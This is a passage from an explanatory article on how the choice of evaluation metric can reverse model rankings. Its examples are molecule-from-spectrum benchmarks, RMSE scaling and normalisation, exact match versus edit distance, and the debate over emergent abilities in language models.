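The random molecules are never right, but their distance falls from 21.11 with one guess to 18.26 with ten. With ten guesses each, the random baseline has a slightly smaller distance than MSNovelist, an older method. Comparing MSNovelist's ten guesses with only one random guess would make it look useful, because its distance is smaller in that comparison.

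DiffMS ranks the correct molecule first more often than FOAM does, but FOAM's top-10 accuracy is more than twice as high. DiffMS builds a molecule by gradually removing noise from its bonds. FOAM starts from DiffMS's suggestions and molecules from PubChem, alters them at random, and keeps those whose predicted spectra fit the measured one.

MS-GPT has the right answer among its ten guesses more often than FOAM (13.21% vs. 10.28%), but FOAM's best guess is closer to the truth on both distance measures. Their first guesses are almost equally far from the truth. Taking the best of ten guesses instead of the first halves FOAM's distance but reduces MS-GPT's by only 13%, about the same proportion as for random molecules. MS-GPT generates molecules from several versions of a predicted fingerprint and ranks them mainly by how often they appear and how well they fit the fingerprint. Its ten guesses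 may be too similar to cover many alternatives.

Nie and Gao report similar reversals on NPLIB1, a smaller benchmark of natural products with about 800 test spectra. Their method, FlowMS, also starts from random bonds and refines them. MS-BART is a language model that translates fingerprints into molecules.

| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Graph distance, first guess | Top-10 accuracy | Graph distance, best of 10 | Similarity, best of 10 |
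|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMS | 8.34% | 11.95 | 15.44% | 9.23 | 0.47 |
| MS-BART | 7.45% | 9.66 | 10.99% | 8.31 | 0.51 |
| FlowMS | 9.15% | 9.32 | 12.05% | 7.96 | 0.51 |

With either one guess or ten, DiffMS is right more often than MS-BART, but MS-BART is closer. Zhao and colleagues list smaller distances for DiffMS, 10.46 and 8.54, but these are still larger than MS-BART's.

FlowMS has higher top-1 accuracy than DiffMS but lower top-10 accuracy. Its top-1 lead is only six or seven spectra and could be due to chance. Nie and Gao suggest that DiffMS's longer sampling process produces more varied guesses. The distances fit this explanation, since going from one guess to ten reduces the best guess's distance by 2.72 for DiffMS and 1.36 for FlowMS. However, DiffMS's first guesses are so much farther off that FlowMS's best of ten is still closer.

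These reversals are a minority. Zhao and colleagues list nine methods on NPLIB1, and top-10 accuracy and best-of-10 graph distance disagree about which method is better in seven of the 36 pairs. On MassSpecGym, the two measures disagree on five of 42 pairs, after excluding three pairs with equal accuracy.

### When missing answers decide the distance

*GEMS* (Acikalin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like another reversal. GEMS starts with up to five PubChem molecules that have the right formula, never including the answer, and improves them by swapping bonds. FRIGID generates molecules and then rebuilds the parts that don't fit the spectrum. On NPLIB1, GEMS is right more often than FRIGID with one guess (29.64% against 25.03%) and with ten (50.81% against 33.37%). But FRIGID has the smaller graph distance both with one guess (7.10 against 7.73) and with ten (5.56 against 6.08).

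This reversal may come from the treatment of missing answers. Acikalin and colleagues assign a distance of 100 to a spectrum for which a method has no usable guess, while random molecules on MassSpecGym have an average distance of about 21. GEMS had no starting molecule for 17 of the 803 spectra, which adds 17 × 100/803 ≈ 2.1 to its average distance. If FRIGID's averages contain no such penalties, GEMS would have the smaller distance at both list lengths with any penalty below about 70.

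The penalty has an even larger effect on Acikalin and colleagues' reproduction of MS-GPT. The model had no usable guess for 3,295 of the 17,556 spectra in MassSpecGym, and those 3,295 account for 18.77 of its average first-guess distance of 25.15. It therefore looks worse than random molecules on distance, even though its first guess is right 23.23% of the time.

Missing answers don't explain every case. On MassSpecGym, GEMS has the right answer among ten guesses four times as often as FOAM (41.33% against 10.28%), but FOAM's graph distance is smaller (6.06 against 8.26). The penalty adds 1.1 to GEMS's figure, so FOAM's distance would still be smaller without it. GEMS has the higher Tanimoto similarity (0.61 against 0.53), so the two distance measures also disagree with each other.

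Data leakage affects some of the published accuracies. Liu and colleagues report that FRIGID's top-1 accuracy on MassSpecGym was revised from 18.29% to 9.05%. Its spectrum encoder had been trained on simulated spectra of molecules chosen to resemble the test molecules. *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in MS/MS Structural Elucidation* (2026) compared 100 test molecules with that encoder's training data and found that most had a similarity above 0.8 to at least one training molecule. GEMS uses encoders released with FRIGID, so its accuracy may be inflated too.

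With the new encoder, FRIGID's top-1 accuracy fell by half, but the graph distance of its first guess improved from 13.49 to 12.60.

### Finding the answer and choosing it

Nie and Gao argue that close guesses help chemists even when no guess is exactly right, because they suggest which structures to consider. A first guess can help in this way without further work. The best of ten guesses has a smaller distance, but this helps only if the chemist can tell which of the ten is closest, for example by obtaining each candidate and measuring its spectrum. Longer lists require more of these checks.

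GEMS shows how much can depend on this choice. On NPLIB1, its search found the right molecule for 57.78% of spectra but ranked it first for only 29.64%. When Acikalin and colleagues ranked the same candidates with the true molecule's fingerprint instead of the predicted one, the right molecule came first for 56.66%, but real users don't have the true fingerprint. A more realistic method, reordering the top ten guesses by how well their predicted spectra matched the measured one, raised top-1 accuracy by 2.24 percentage points.

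## Choosing and scaling the distance

On MassSpecGym, GEMS's predictions were closer to the true molecules than FOAM's by fingerprint similarity, but FOAM's were closer by graph distance. What counts as closer depends on the distance evaluators choose. Even when the answers are numbers, evaluators have to decide how heavily to weight large errors and what to divide the errors by.

### How much a large miss counts

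Suppose three models predict the delivery times of ten parcels. Model C is off by 1 hour on six parcels and by 10 hours on four. Model D is off by 3 hours on nine parcels and by 13 hours on one. Model E is off by 4.5 hours on every parcel.

| Measure | Model C | Model D | Model E | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | C |
| Mean error | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.5 | D |
| RMSE | 6.37 | 5.0 | 4.5 | E |

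A different model does best on each measure. C's four large misses make up 87% of its total absolute error and 98.5% of its total squared error, but its median error would stay at 1 hour even if each of those misses were 100 hours.

RMSE and mean error together give a lower bound on the largest error. RMSE squared divided by the mean error is an average of the absolute errors, weighted by their own size, so the largest error must be at least that big. *A Visualization for Comparative Analysis of Regression Models* (2026) compares a model with a mean error of 0.5 and an RMSE of 15.81 with another whose figures are 7.86 and 9.88. For the first model, 15.81²/0.5 ≈ 500, so at least one error must be about 500 or larger. A set of 1,000 predictions with one error of 500 and no others would produce these figures.

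On large benchmarks, the choice of distance tends to move models by a few places without overturning the ranking. *QuitoBench* (2026), a test of time-series forecasting, ranked models by absolute and by squared error over 232,200 evaluations. The same model came first under both, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.733 (1 would mean identical orders). Models in the middle of the table moved by up to three places.

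Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that neither measure is inherently better. RMSE suits normally distributed errors, and MAE suits errors with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. These pairings follow from the probability density of an error $e$, which is proportional to $\exp(-e^2/2\sigma^2)$ under a normal distribution and to $\exp(-|e|/b)$ under a Laplace distribution, where $\sigma$ and $b$ set the spread. Multiplying these densities over all items adds the exponents, so the model with the smallest total squared error makes the data most probable if errors are normal, and the model with the smallest total absolute error does so if they are Laplacian.

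Real errors may be neither normal nor Laplacian. RMSE is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error for normal errors and 1.41 times for Laplacian ones. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), the ratio was about 1.54 for a model of Californian house prices (0.5085 to 0.3308) and 1.86 for one of household electricity use (0.0401 to 0.0216), which suggests even longer tails. Hodson recommends other measures in such cases. But this argument is about which model best explains the data, not how much harm misses do. If one miss of 10 hours harms a customer more than ten misses of 1 hour, squaring the errors makes sense whatever their distribution.

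Squaring also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the reference answers. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) calculates this effect for materials data that software collects from published papers. A mistaken unit can shift a value by a factor of 1,000, which is 3 on a logarithmic scale, while a correct record typically scatters by about 0.043. The mistake adds as much to the squared loss as about 5,000 correct records, compared with about 70 under absolute error. The calculation concerns training, but the same arithmetic applies to a test score. Absolute error reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it, since it doesn't distinguish a wrong value from an unusual correct one.

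Some fields use penalties that grow even faster than the square of the error. *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* (2026) predicts how many flights remain before simulated aircraft engines fail. NASA's score for this task grows exponentially with the size of the error and treats early and late predictions differently. Adjusting the sensor readings for operating conditions lowered the RMSE of one type of model in all ten training runs on one dataset, but worsened the NASA score in eight of them. In the run examined in detail, the score rose because the contribution from predictions that were too low went from about 11,924 to 12,602, while the contribution from those that were too high stayed near 690.

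### Scales that differ from item to item

Normalising can reverse the order of two models when each item has its own scale. Suppose the true values are 10 and 1,000:

| | Errors | RMSE | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5 and 10 | 7.9 | 0.354 |
| Second model | 1 and 50 | 35.4 | 0.079 |

The first model has the lower RMSE, but its miss of 5 is half of the true value of 10. With $e_i$ for the error on item $i$ and $s_i$ for its scale, the formula is

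$$\text{relative RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{e_i}{s_i}\right)^2}$$

Each squared error is therefore weighted by $1/s_i^2$. Here the item with a true value of 10 gets 10,000 times the weight of the other item. This weighting is reasonable for a shop where the same percentage error matters equally on small and large orders, but not for one that pays for every missing unit.

Dividing an error by a very small scale can make the result very large. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) shows that when the error stays at 1, the percentage error grows as the true value shrinks and is infinite at zero. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) divided a model's error on each time series by the error of a simple forecast that repeats earlier values. One Danish hydropower series hardly changed, so its divisor was close to zero. That one series among 47 raised the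 average scaled error of two neural models to around a million, although their results on the other 46 were not unusual.

As a remedy, the study excluded the series and compared models mainly by their rank on each series. Ranks and medians keep one series from dominating, but they also hide rare failures that matter. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) therefore recommends the mean of the scaled scores. When models forecast a level that retail sales would stay below 99% of the time, one model was among the best by the mean and among the worst by the median. The test covered only 28 days. If days are independent, sales of about three-quarters of products would never exceed a correct forecast in that time, so the median product gives little sign of a forecast that is too low. The hydropower case is more a reason to avoid tiny divisors than a reason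 to avoid the mean.

### Range, standard deviation or mean

Scaling every error in the dataset by the same constant keeps the models in the same order, but the choice of constant affects how good the result looks. In an example adapted from *Performance metrics in machine learning*, the true values are the whole numbers from 40 to 60 and a model always answers 45, which gives an RMSE of 7.85.

| Divisor | Value | Normalised RMSE |
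|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 0.16 |
| Range | 20 | 0.39 |
| Standard deviation | 6.06 | 1.30 |

Only the last figure makes it obvious that the model is useless. Always guessing the mean of the true values gives an RMSE equal to their standard deviation, so a model does worse than that constant guess if its RMSE divided by the standard deviation is above 1.

Dividing by the range has no such benchmark, and a single extreme value can stretch the range and make every model look better. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) points out that a range-normalised RMSE of 0.05 may be good when values vary across the full range from 0 to 1,000, but poor when their natural fluctuations are only about a hundredth of the range. Dividing by the mean makes sense only if zero on the scale means none of the quantity. An RMSE of 2 degrees is 20% of a mean temperature of 10 °C but only 0.7% of the same temperature in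 kelvin.

*Temporal Data and Short-Time Averages Improve Multiphase Mass Flow Metering* (2026) reports RMSE divided by the mean and RMSE divided by the range, because its flow measurements vary widely. Its main measure is the 95th percentile of relative error, which it describes as often the most important figure in industry.

### When datasets are pooled

The choice of scaling constant can change how models rank once evaluators average errors over several datasets. *RELISH* (2026), which adapts language models to predict numbers, uses datasets with scales from 0–5 to 0–100. Averaging the raw RMSEs would give the translation dataset, scored from 0 to 100, far more influence than the others, so the study divides each RMSE by the dataset's range.

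Suppose model F has an RMSE of 0.5 on a 0–5 scale and 6 on a 0–100 scale, while model G has RMSEs of 0.7 and 4. The true values have a standard deviation of 1.4 on the first scale and 8 on the second.

| Average over the two datasets | Model F | Model G | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw RMSE | 3.25 | 2.35 | G |
| RMSE divided by range | 0.08 | 0.09 | F |
| RMSE divided by standard deviation | 0.55 | 0.50 | G |

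Most true values on the 0–100 scale lie close together, so dividing by the range makes the errors look small. Dividing by the standard deviation instead restores much of their weight.

A geometric mean avoids this problem because it multiplies the errors and takes a root, so a dataset's constant changes every model's result by the same factor. G stays ahead for any choice of constants because 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 is less than 0.5 × 6 = 3. But halving a negligible error counts as much as halving a serious one. *xRFM* (2025) reduces this effect by adding 0.01 to every error first, which makes the result depend slightly on the scale again.

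For some comparisons, *xRFM* also rescales each dataset so that the best method scores 0 and the worst scores 1. This makes the order of two methods depend on which other methods are included. Suppose one method has errors of 10 and 13 on two datasets, and another has 12 and 10. If a third method has errors of 20 and 12, the first two have average rescaled scores of 0.5 and 0.1. If the third has errors of 11 and 40 instead, those averages become 0.05 and 0.5, and the order reverses although the first two methods' errors are the same.

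The same problem arises when a single model predicts several quantities. Lieberman, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learned Observation Operators for Artificial Intelligence Weather Forecasting Models*, trained networks to predict the difference between a satellite instrument's readings and those that a weather model implies. The standard deviation of this difference ranges from 0.14 to 8.63 kelvin across the instrument's 22 channels. Under clear skies, a network given 64 levels of the atmosphere had a lower error in kelvin than one given 127 (0.602 against 0.611), but a higher error after scaling by each channel's standard deviation (0.380 against 0.373).

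Another of their comparisons depends on whether the square root is taken before or after averaging across channels. They found that training on scaled outputs works better than training on kelvin, with errors of 0.952 and 0.979 kelvin, each an average of 22 per-channel RMSEs. Averaging the squared errors over all channels before taking the root gives about 1.33 kelvin for the network trained on scaled outputs and 1.30 for the one trained on kelvin, so the second now has the lower error. It does better on several of the channels with the largest errors, and squaring gives those channels more weight.

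### What the distance compares

For molecules, evaluators also have to choose which features to compare. Tanimoto similarity usually compares ECFP4 fingerprints, which record each atom's surroundings up to two bonds away. In graph distance, double and triple bonds count for more than single ones.

Oga, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Mass*, compared fingerprint similarity with bond-edit distance on all 603 million pairs of molecules in MassSpecGym. They found 2,853 pairs with a fingerprint similarity of at least 0.999 that were at least 10 bond edits apart. The median distance among these pairs was 16 edits, and the largest was 109.

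Repeated units explain the mismatch, because the fingerprint records which atomic surroundings occur but not how often. Tetradecanoic acid has a chain of 14 carbon atoms, and pentacosanoic acid has one of 25. Carbons in the middle of either chain have identical surroundings, so the 11 extra CH₂ units add nothing to the fingerprint. The two acids have a similarity of 1 but a graph distance of 11. In 43.5% of the pairs, the two molecules differ by a whole number of CH₂ units.

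Only about one pair in 211,000 shows this extreme disagreement, but a model's guess and the correct answer aren't a random pair. A model that gets the building blocks right but miscounts them will produce this kind of error. Knowing the chemical formula rules out an extra CH₂ unit, but Blake, Deane and Imrie (2026), in *On the limitations of molecular representations*, also found identical fingerprints when a carbon moves from one chain to another or a side group changes position, and these changes leave the formula the same.

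Less extreme disagreements are common. Across pairs of fairly similar molecules, Blake and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.63 between ECFP4 similarity and graph distance, where −1 would mean the two always agree. For another fingerprint, which records pairs of atoms and the number of bonds between them, the correlation was −0.82. ECFP4 can also understate similarity. It gave a score of only 0.276 to one pair with nearly the same bond structure.

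Blake and colleagues divided graph distance by the total bond weight of the two molecules, since a few wrong bonds matter less in a large molecule. Oga and colleagues give figures that show the size of this effect: a distance of 10 equals 71% of the bond weight of a small molecule and 12% of that of a large one. This is another scale that varies from item to item, so it can reverse a ranking. (Crystals pose a similar choice between comparing the positions of atoms and comparing physical properties such as energy.)

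The choice of features changes the order of models on the MassSpecGym leaderboard that Liu and colleagues compiled. FRIGID's first guesses have a higher fingerprint similarity than FOAM's (0.39 against 0.35) but a slightly larger graph distance (12.60 against 12.21). MolForge, which turns predicted fingerprints into molecules, has a higher similarity than DiffMS (0.31 against 0.28), but its graph distance is more than twice as large (31.77 against 13.96). Missing answers or molecules of the wrong size could explain the large gap in graph distance.

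Even two scores with the same name may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues scored the same set of FRIGID's guesses with different settings. The average similarity of the first guess ranged from 0.32 to 0.40, depending on the fingerprint's length and the radius it covered around each atom. The average graph distance was 12.6 or 38.0, depending on when the program stopped attempting an exact calculation. These differences are larger than many of the gaps between models.

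### When a near miss has value

A distance is useful only if a smaller value means a more useful answer. A temperature forecast that is off by one degree is nearly as good as a perfect one, and a search party that starts 2 km from a lost hiker is better placed than one that starts 50 km away. But a password with one wrong character is rejected, just like one that is entirely wrong.

Molecules can fall into either group. Mick, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Data Fusion and Contrastive Alignment for Unconstrained IR Molecular Structure Elucidation*, object that exact match counts informative near misses the same as random failures. They break errors down by features such as rings, chain lengths and functional groups, the small groups of atoms that often determine how a molecule reacts. Nie and Gao also value close guesses because of the structures those guesses suggest. But Mick and colleagues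 note that molecules with the same functional groups can differ in reactivity and biological activity because their atoms are connected differently.

To measure how much such differences can matter, Blake and colleagues examined about 40,000 groups of molecules that had identical ECFP4 fingerprints and had been through the same laboratory test. In about half of the groups, the strongest and weakest effects differed at least twofold, and in more than 5,000 groups they differed more than tenfold. In one example, a small change in the length of a connecting chain altered potency 180-fold. A perfect similarity score therefore doesn't guarantee similar activity, though these proportions may not hold for a model's mistakes, because chemists don't choose molecules for testing at random.

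Some drugs, such as levodopa for Parkinson's disease, work in only one of two mirror-image forms. Both forms have the same atoms and bonds, so the graph distance between them is zero. Liu and colleagues count a guess of the wrong form as correct because mass spectra often can't distinguish the two. When they also required the right spatial arrangement, FRIGID's top-1 accuracy fell from 9.05% to 4.97%. The looser rule is fair for judging how well a model uses a spectrum, but a chemist who has to make the active form needs the stricter one.

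A near miss that is useless as it stands may still be easy to correct. If an eight-character password drawn from 94 possible characters has one wrong character, there are only 8 × 93 = 744 corrections to try. A computer can try them all almost instantly if the system allows unlimited attempts, but it will very likely fail if the account locks after five. The direction of the miss can also matter, since a carpenter can trim a plank that is a centimetre too long but can't use one that is too short.

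FRIGID's repair step shows that distance doesn't reliably predict which wrong guesses can be repaired. Ten rounds of rebuilding the parts that didn't fit the spectrum raised its top-10 accuracy from 9.82% to 12.23%, but lowered its best-of-10 graph distance only from 11.65 to 11.41. If nothing else changed, the best guesses for the newly solved molecules had been about 10 bond edits from the correct structure on average, so many of them were not near misses.

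Which model is better can depend on the cost of repairing close answers. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 euros, a close answer is worth 100 euros minus the cost of repairing it, and a distant answer is worth nothing. Model A is right 50% of the time and never close otherwise, while model B is right 30% of the time and close another 40%. If a repair costs 30 euros, B is worth 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 58 euros per item and A is worth 50. If a repair costs 60 euros, B is worth only 46. The two models are equal when a repair costs 50 euros, a figure that accuracy and average distance don't provide.

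## Outputs with many parts: exact match and partial credit in language models

Some answers have many parts, such as the digits of a sum or the words of a sentence. Exact match gives no credit for a partly correct answer, while the share of wrong tokens and the edit distance take the correct parts into account. The longer the answers, the more the two kinds of score can differ.

### Why long answers rarely match exactly

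Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and a mistake on one token doesn't affect the others. The probability that all $L$ tokens are right is then

$$\text{exact-match accuracy} = p^L$$

and the average number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$.

| Token accuracy, $p$ | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 37% |

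The same gain in token accuracy $p$ raises exact-match accuracy much more when $p$ is high than when it is low. On ten-token answers, raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.59 increases exact-match accuracy from 0.1% to 0.5%, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 increases it from 35% to 90%. The slope of $p^L$ is $Lp^{L-1}$, which for ten tokens is about 0.02 at $p = 0.5$ and 9.1 at $p = 0.99$.

This formula explains why steady progress can look sudden under exact match, but it can't explain a ranking reversal. If each model's $p$ is the same for every token and errors are independent, the model with the higher $p$ does better on both measures.

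### Clustered errors

In practice, token errors aren't independent. Suppose two models each produce 100 outputs of ten tokens. Model A gets 60 outputs entirely right and half the tokens wrong in each of the other 40. Model B gets exactly one token wrong in every output.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | 60% | 0% |
| Token error rate | 20% | 10% |
| Exact-match accuracy if errors were independent | 11% | 35% |

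A makes twice as many token errors as B, but they all fall in 40 outputs, so the other 60 are correct. B's errors are spread evenly, so every output contains at least one. When all outputs have the same length, the product formula for mean error also applies here, with severity as the share of tokens that are wrong in the wrong outputs. The mean error is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for A and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for B.

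We can therefore infer little about exact-match accuracy from a token error rate unless we know how the errors cluster. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ and $L$ tokens per output, exact-match accuracy can be anywhere from $1 - L\varepsilon$ (or zero, if that is negative) to $1 - \varepsilon$. For ten tokens and an error rate of 10%, the range is 0% to 90%.

Language models make clustered errors for at least two reasons. They write one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so an early mistake can cause more. Questions also differ in difficulty. If a model's token accuracy is 100% on half the questions and 80% on the rest, its average is 90%, but its exact-match accuracy on ten-token answers is (100% + 11%)/2 ≈ 55%, compared with 35% if its token accuracy were 90% on every question. A single hard token in every answer lowers exact-match accuracy instead. If nine tokens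 are always right and the tenth is right half the time, the token error rate is 5% and exact-match accuracy is 50%, compared with 60% if all ten tokens were equally hard.

In *REASSERT*, White and Krinke (2020) found a small reversal of this kind in computer code. They compared neural networks that write asserts, the lines in a software test that check whether a result is correct. On 18,817 test items, the Reformer network matched the developer's assert exactly 28% of the time, against 18% for an older network, ATLAS. But Reformer's mean edit distance, counted in tokens, was slightly larger (4.00 against 3.85). Dividing each mean by the network's error rate gives about 5.6 edits per wrong assert for Reformer and 4.7 for ATLAS.

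White and Krinke consider the two networks essentially equal on edit distance, and the means differ only slightly. Reformer's advantage is at short distances, with 43% of its asserts at most one edit from the reference, compared with 37% for ATLAS, so the error curves must cross.

A third network, TestNMT, shows how one recurring flaw can greatly lower exact-match accuracy. It put a placeholder for an unknown word into 80% of its asserts, so none of those could match. Only 7% of its asserts matched exactly, although its mean distance of 5.07 was not much larger than the other networks'.

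### The dispute over emergent abilities

The relation between token accuracy and exact match is central to a dispute about how language models improve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

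*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites earlier results on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was right 1% of the time, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%. If we treat each sum as three independent digits, the digit accuracies would be about 22%, 43% and 93%, a much steadier rise. Model size also increased thirteenfold in the second step, compared with twofold in the first.

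Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this idea into a general explanation. They assumed that a model's loss per token, the cross-entropy, falls smoothly as the model grows. Token accuracy is then $p = e^{-\text{loss}}$, exact-match accuracy is about $p^L$, and edit distance is about $L(1-p)$. For example, suppose the loss is 0.8 for the smallest model and halves with every tenfold increase in size:

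| Relative size | Loss per token | Token accuracy | Exact match on 10 tokens | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |

On a 100-question test, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and seem unable to do the task, although it gets nearly half the tokens right. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors aren't really independent, but found that treating them as independent reproduced the shape of published jumps.

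They tested the explanation on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped at the largest size, but performance on the same outputs improved smoothly with model size when scored by token edit distance. With more test questions, even the small models had an exact-match accuracy above chance.

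Schaeffer and colleagues next examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92% of the claimed abilities. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

A multiple-choice answer has only one part, so $p^L$ doesn't explain jumps in its grade. A threshold can cause them instead, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in general terms. If the right option's probability rises from 24% to 26% and three wrong options share the rest equally, the grade goes from 0 to 1. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the outcome.

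Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose by training networks of different sizes to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size, but an ability seemed to emerge when they counted a sequence as correct only if the network got every character right. This shows that a measure can produce a jump by itself, though not that every jump arises this way. They said explicitly that language models might still have emergent abilities.

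### Objections to edit distance

A smooth curve under edit distance is weak evidence of steadily improving arithmetic if edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 is one edit away but off by 7,000. Conversely, if the right answer is 10000, an answer of 9999 is off by 1 but needs five edits.

Berti and colleagues also point out that the jump in accuracy remained when there were more test questions. On longer answers, accuracy still rose from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size, though the rise looked gradual on a logarithmic axis. The data fit both descriptions, sudden and gradual. Digit accuracy may have improved steadily, but only the largest model was useful for someone who needs correct sums.

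Wu and Lo (2024) found a more practical problem with edit distance in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which examined a BIG-Bench task where models unscramble words. Exact-match accuracy showed the usual jump, while edit distance improved at first and then levelled off. Most models had nearly the same edit distance on the easy, medium and hard groups of questions, and sometimes did better on a harder group. Edit distance was also only weakly related to exact-match accuracy across models.

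Exact-match accuracy can therefore keep rising after average edit distance levels off. When it does, the product formula implies that the errors have become clustered in fewer answers and the remaining wrong answers are worse on average. A forecast based on edit distance alone would miss the improvement.

Wu and Lo also tried a similarity score that compares the meanings of the output and the answer and gives zero if the output contains a character that the answer lacks. It separated easy questions from hard ones well, but it too predicted exact-match accuracy poorly.

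### Jumps under continuous measures

Exact match and thresholds don't cause every jump, because some jumps remain under a continuous measure. According to Berti and colleagues, Wei and colleagues had already found sharp rises under partial-credit measures on four tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation.

Wu and Lo found more cases by testing 56 language models. Their continuous score uses the probability that a model gives to the right option, as a share of its total probability for all the options. If $q_i$ is this share on question $i$, the score is

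$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - q_i)^2$$

The score rose smoothly on a set of Persian questions, but it still jumped on an arithmetic task and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

They trace these jumps to opposite trends on easy and hard questions. As small models grow, they get better and then worse on easy questions, but get worse and then recover on hard ones. The two trends roughly cancel out, so the overall score stays flat until performance on easy questions starts to rise again. On one hard question, which asks where heat "doesn't" flow, small models gave the right option an average probability of 18% and gave 29% to the option that would be right without the negation.

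Other evidence links jumps in accuracy to training loss instead of model size. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Du and others (2024), who tracked models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters during training. On four of twelve tasks, including MMLU and a set of school math problems, accuracy stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, after which accuracy rose abruptly. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, Du and others still found jumps when they measured performance by the Brier score and by the probability of the right choice.

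These results are evidence against the claim that jumps are only artifacts of the measure. But training loss still doesn't fully predict a model's abilities. Berti and colleagues also cite two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities on a task unlike their training data.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how far sudden jumps in performance depend on the measure used. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) attributes them largely to nonlinear measures such as accuracy, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their suddenness as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* considers a claim of emergence stronger if the jump persists under a different measure or prompt, if it also appears within separate groups of questions, and if researchers can find a change in the model's internal mechanism.

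An experiment by Zhao and others in 2026, described by Berti and colleagues, suggests how both sides could be partly right. Zhao's team trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on counting and addition, starting each from different random values. Near the size where the ability appeared, some networks mostly succeeded and the rest mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trains only one network per size may therefore see a sudden jump even though the chance of success rises gradually.

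In a second experiment, the researchers reset some of the final layers of two language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and trained them again 80 times. The results still formed separate clusters under a continuous loss, so the two groups aren't a product of exact match. This is good evidence that some abrupt differences between models are real, although both models are much smaller than the leading ones.

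Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025), by contrast, found no sharp transition on any benchmark after analysing 1,186 existing models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. This shows that models don't all improve abruptly at the same size, but it doesn't rule out abrupt changes within a model family, because pooling thousands of models can smooth out jumps that happen at different sizes in different families.

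*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looked for abrupt changes within small models and found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted suddenly at the same time. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that debates about measures and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. In Havlík's account, emergent abilities belong to the whole network and can't be derived from the behaviour of single neurons. On this view, even a smooth improvement could be emergent, so score curves can't settle the question. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it leaves open whether forecasters can predict an ability before it appears.

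### From misses to near misses to exact answers

Near misses can show progress before exact answers become common. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) asked models to find a quotation in a 2,772-sentence transcript of the US House of Representatives and return its start and end times in milliseconds. McCammon counted an answer as exact only if both times were right, and as off by one if a boundary was wrong by exactly one sentence.

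The test included six models from Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 families. When the quotation came after the transcript in the prompt, McCammon found that outright misses became off-by-one errors as model size increased, and off-by-one errors became exact answers. When the quotation came first and the transcript was in a simpler format, most near misses became exact answers.

Better prompts had a similar effect on a single model. McCammon gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same passages in eight layouts, with 180 trials per layout and no extra reasoning before the answer. In the table, JSON is the structured format that the transcription software produces.

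| Transcript format and position of the quotation | Exact | Off by one | Further off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence after its times, quotation last | 38.9% | 36.7% | 24.4% |
| JSON, quotation last | 52.2% | 28.3% | 19.4% |
| Sentence between its times, quotation last | 55.0% | 21.1% | 23.9% |
| JSON, quotation first | 83.3% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Sentence before its times, quotation first | 91.1% | 5.0% | 3.9% |

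The best layout had 94 more exact answers than the worst, 57 fewer off-by-one errors and 37 fewer errors of more than one. The layouts in the second and third rows switch order depending on the measure. The JSON layout has fewer exact answers (52.2% against 55.0%) but more answers within one sentence (80.6% against 76.1%). These gaps are only five and eight trials, so the reversal could be due to chance.

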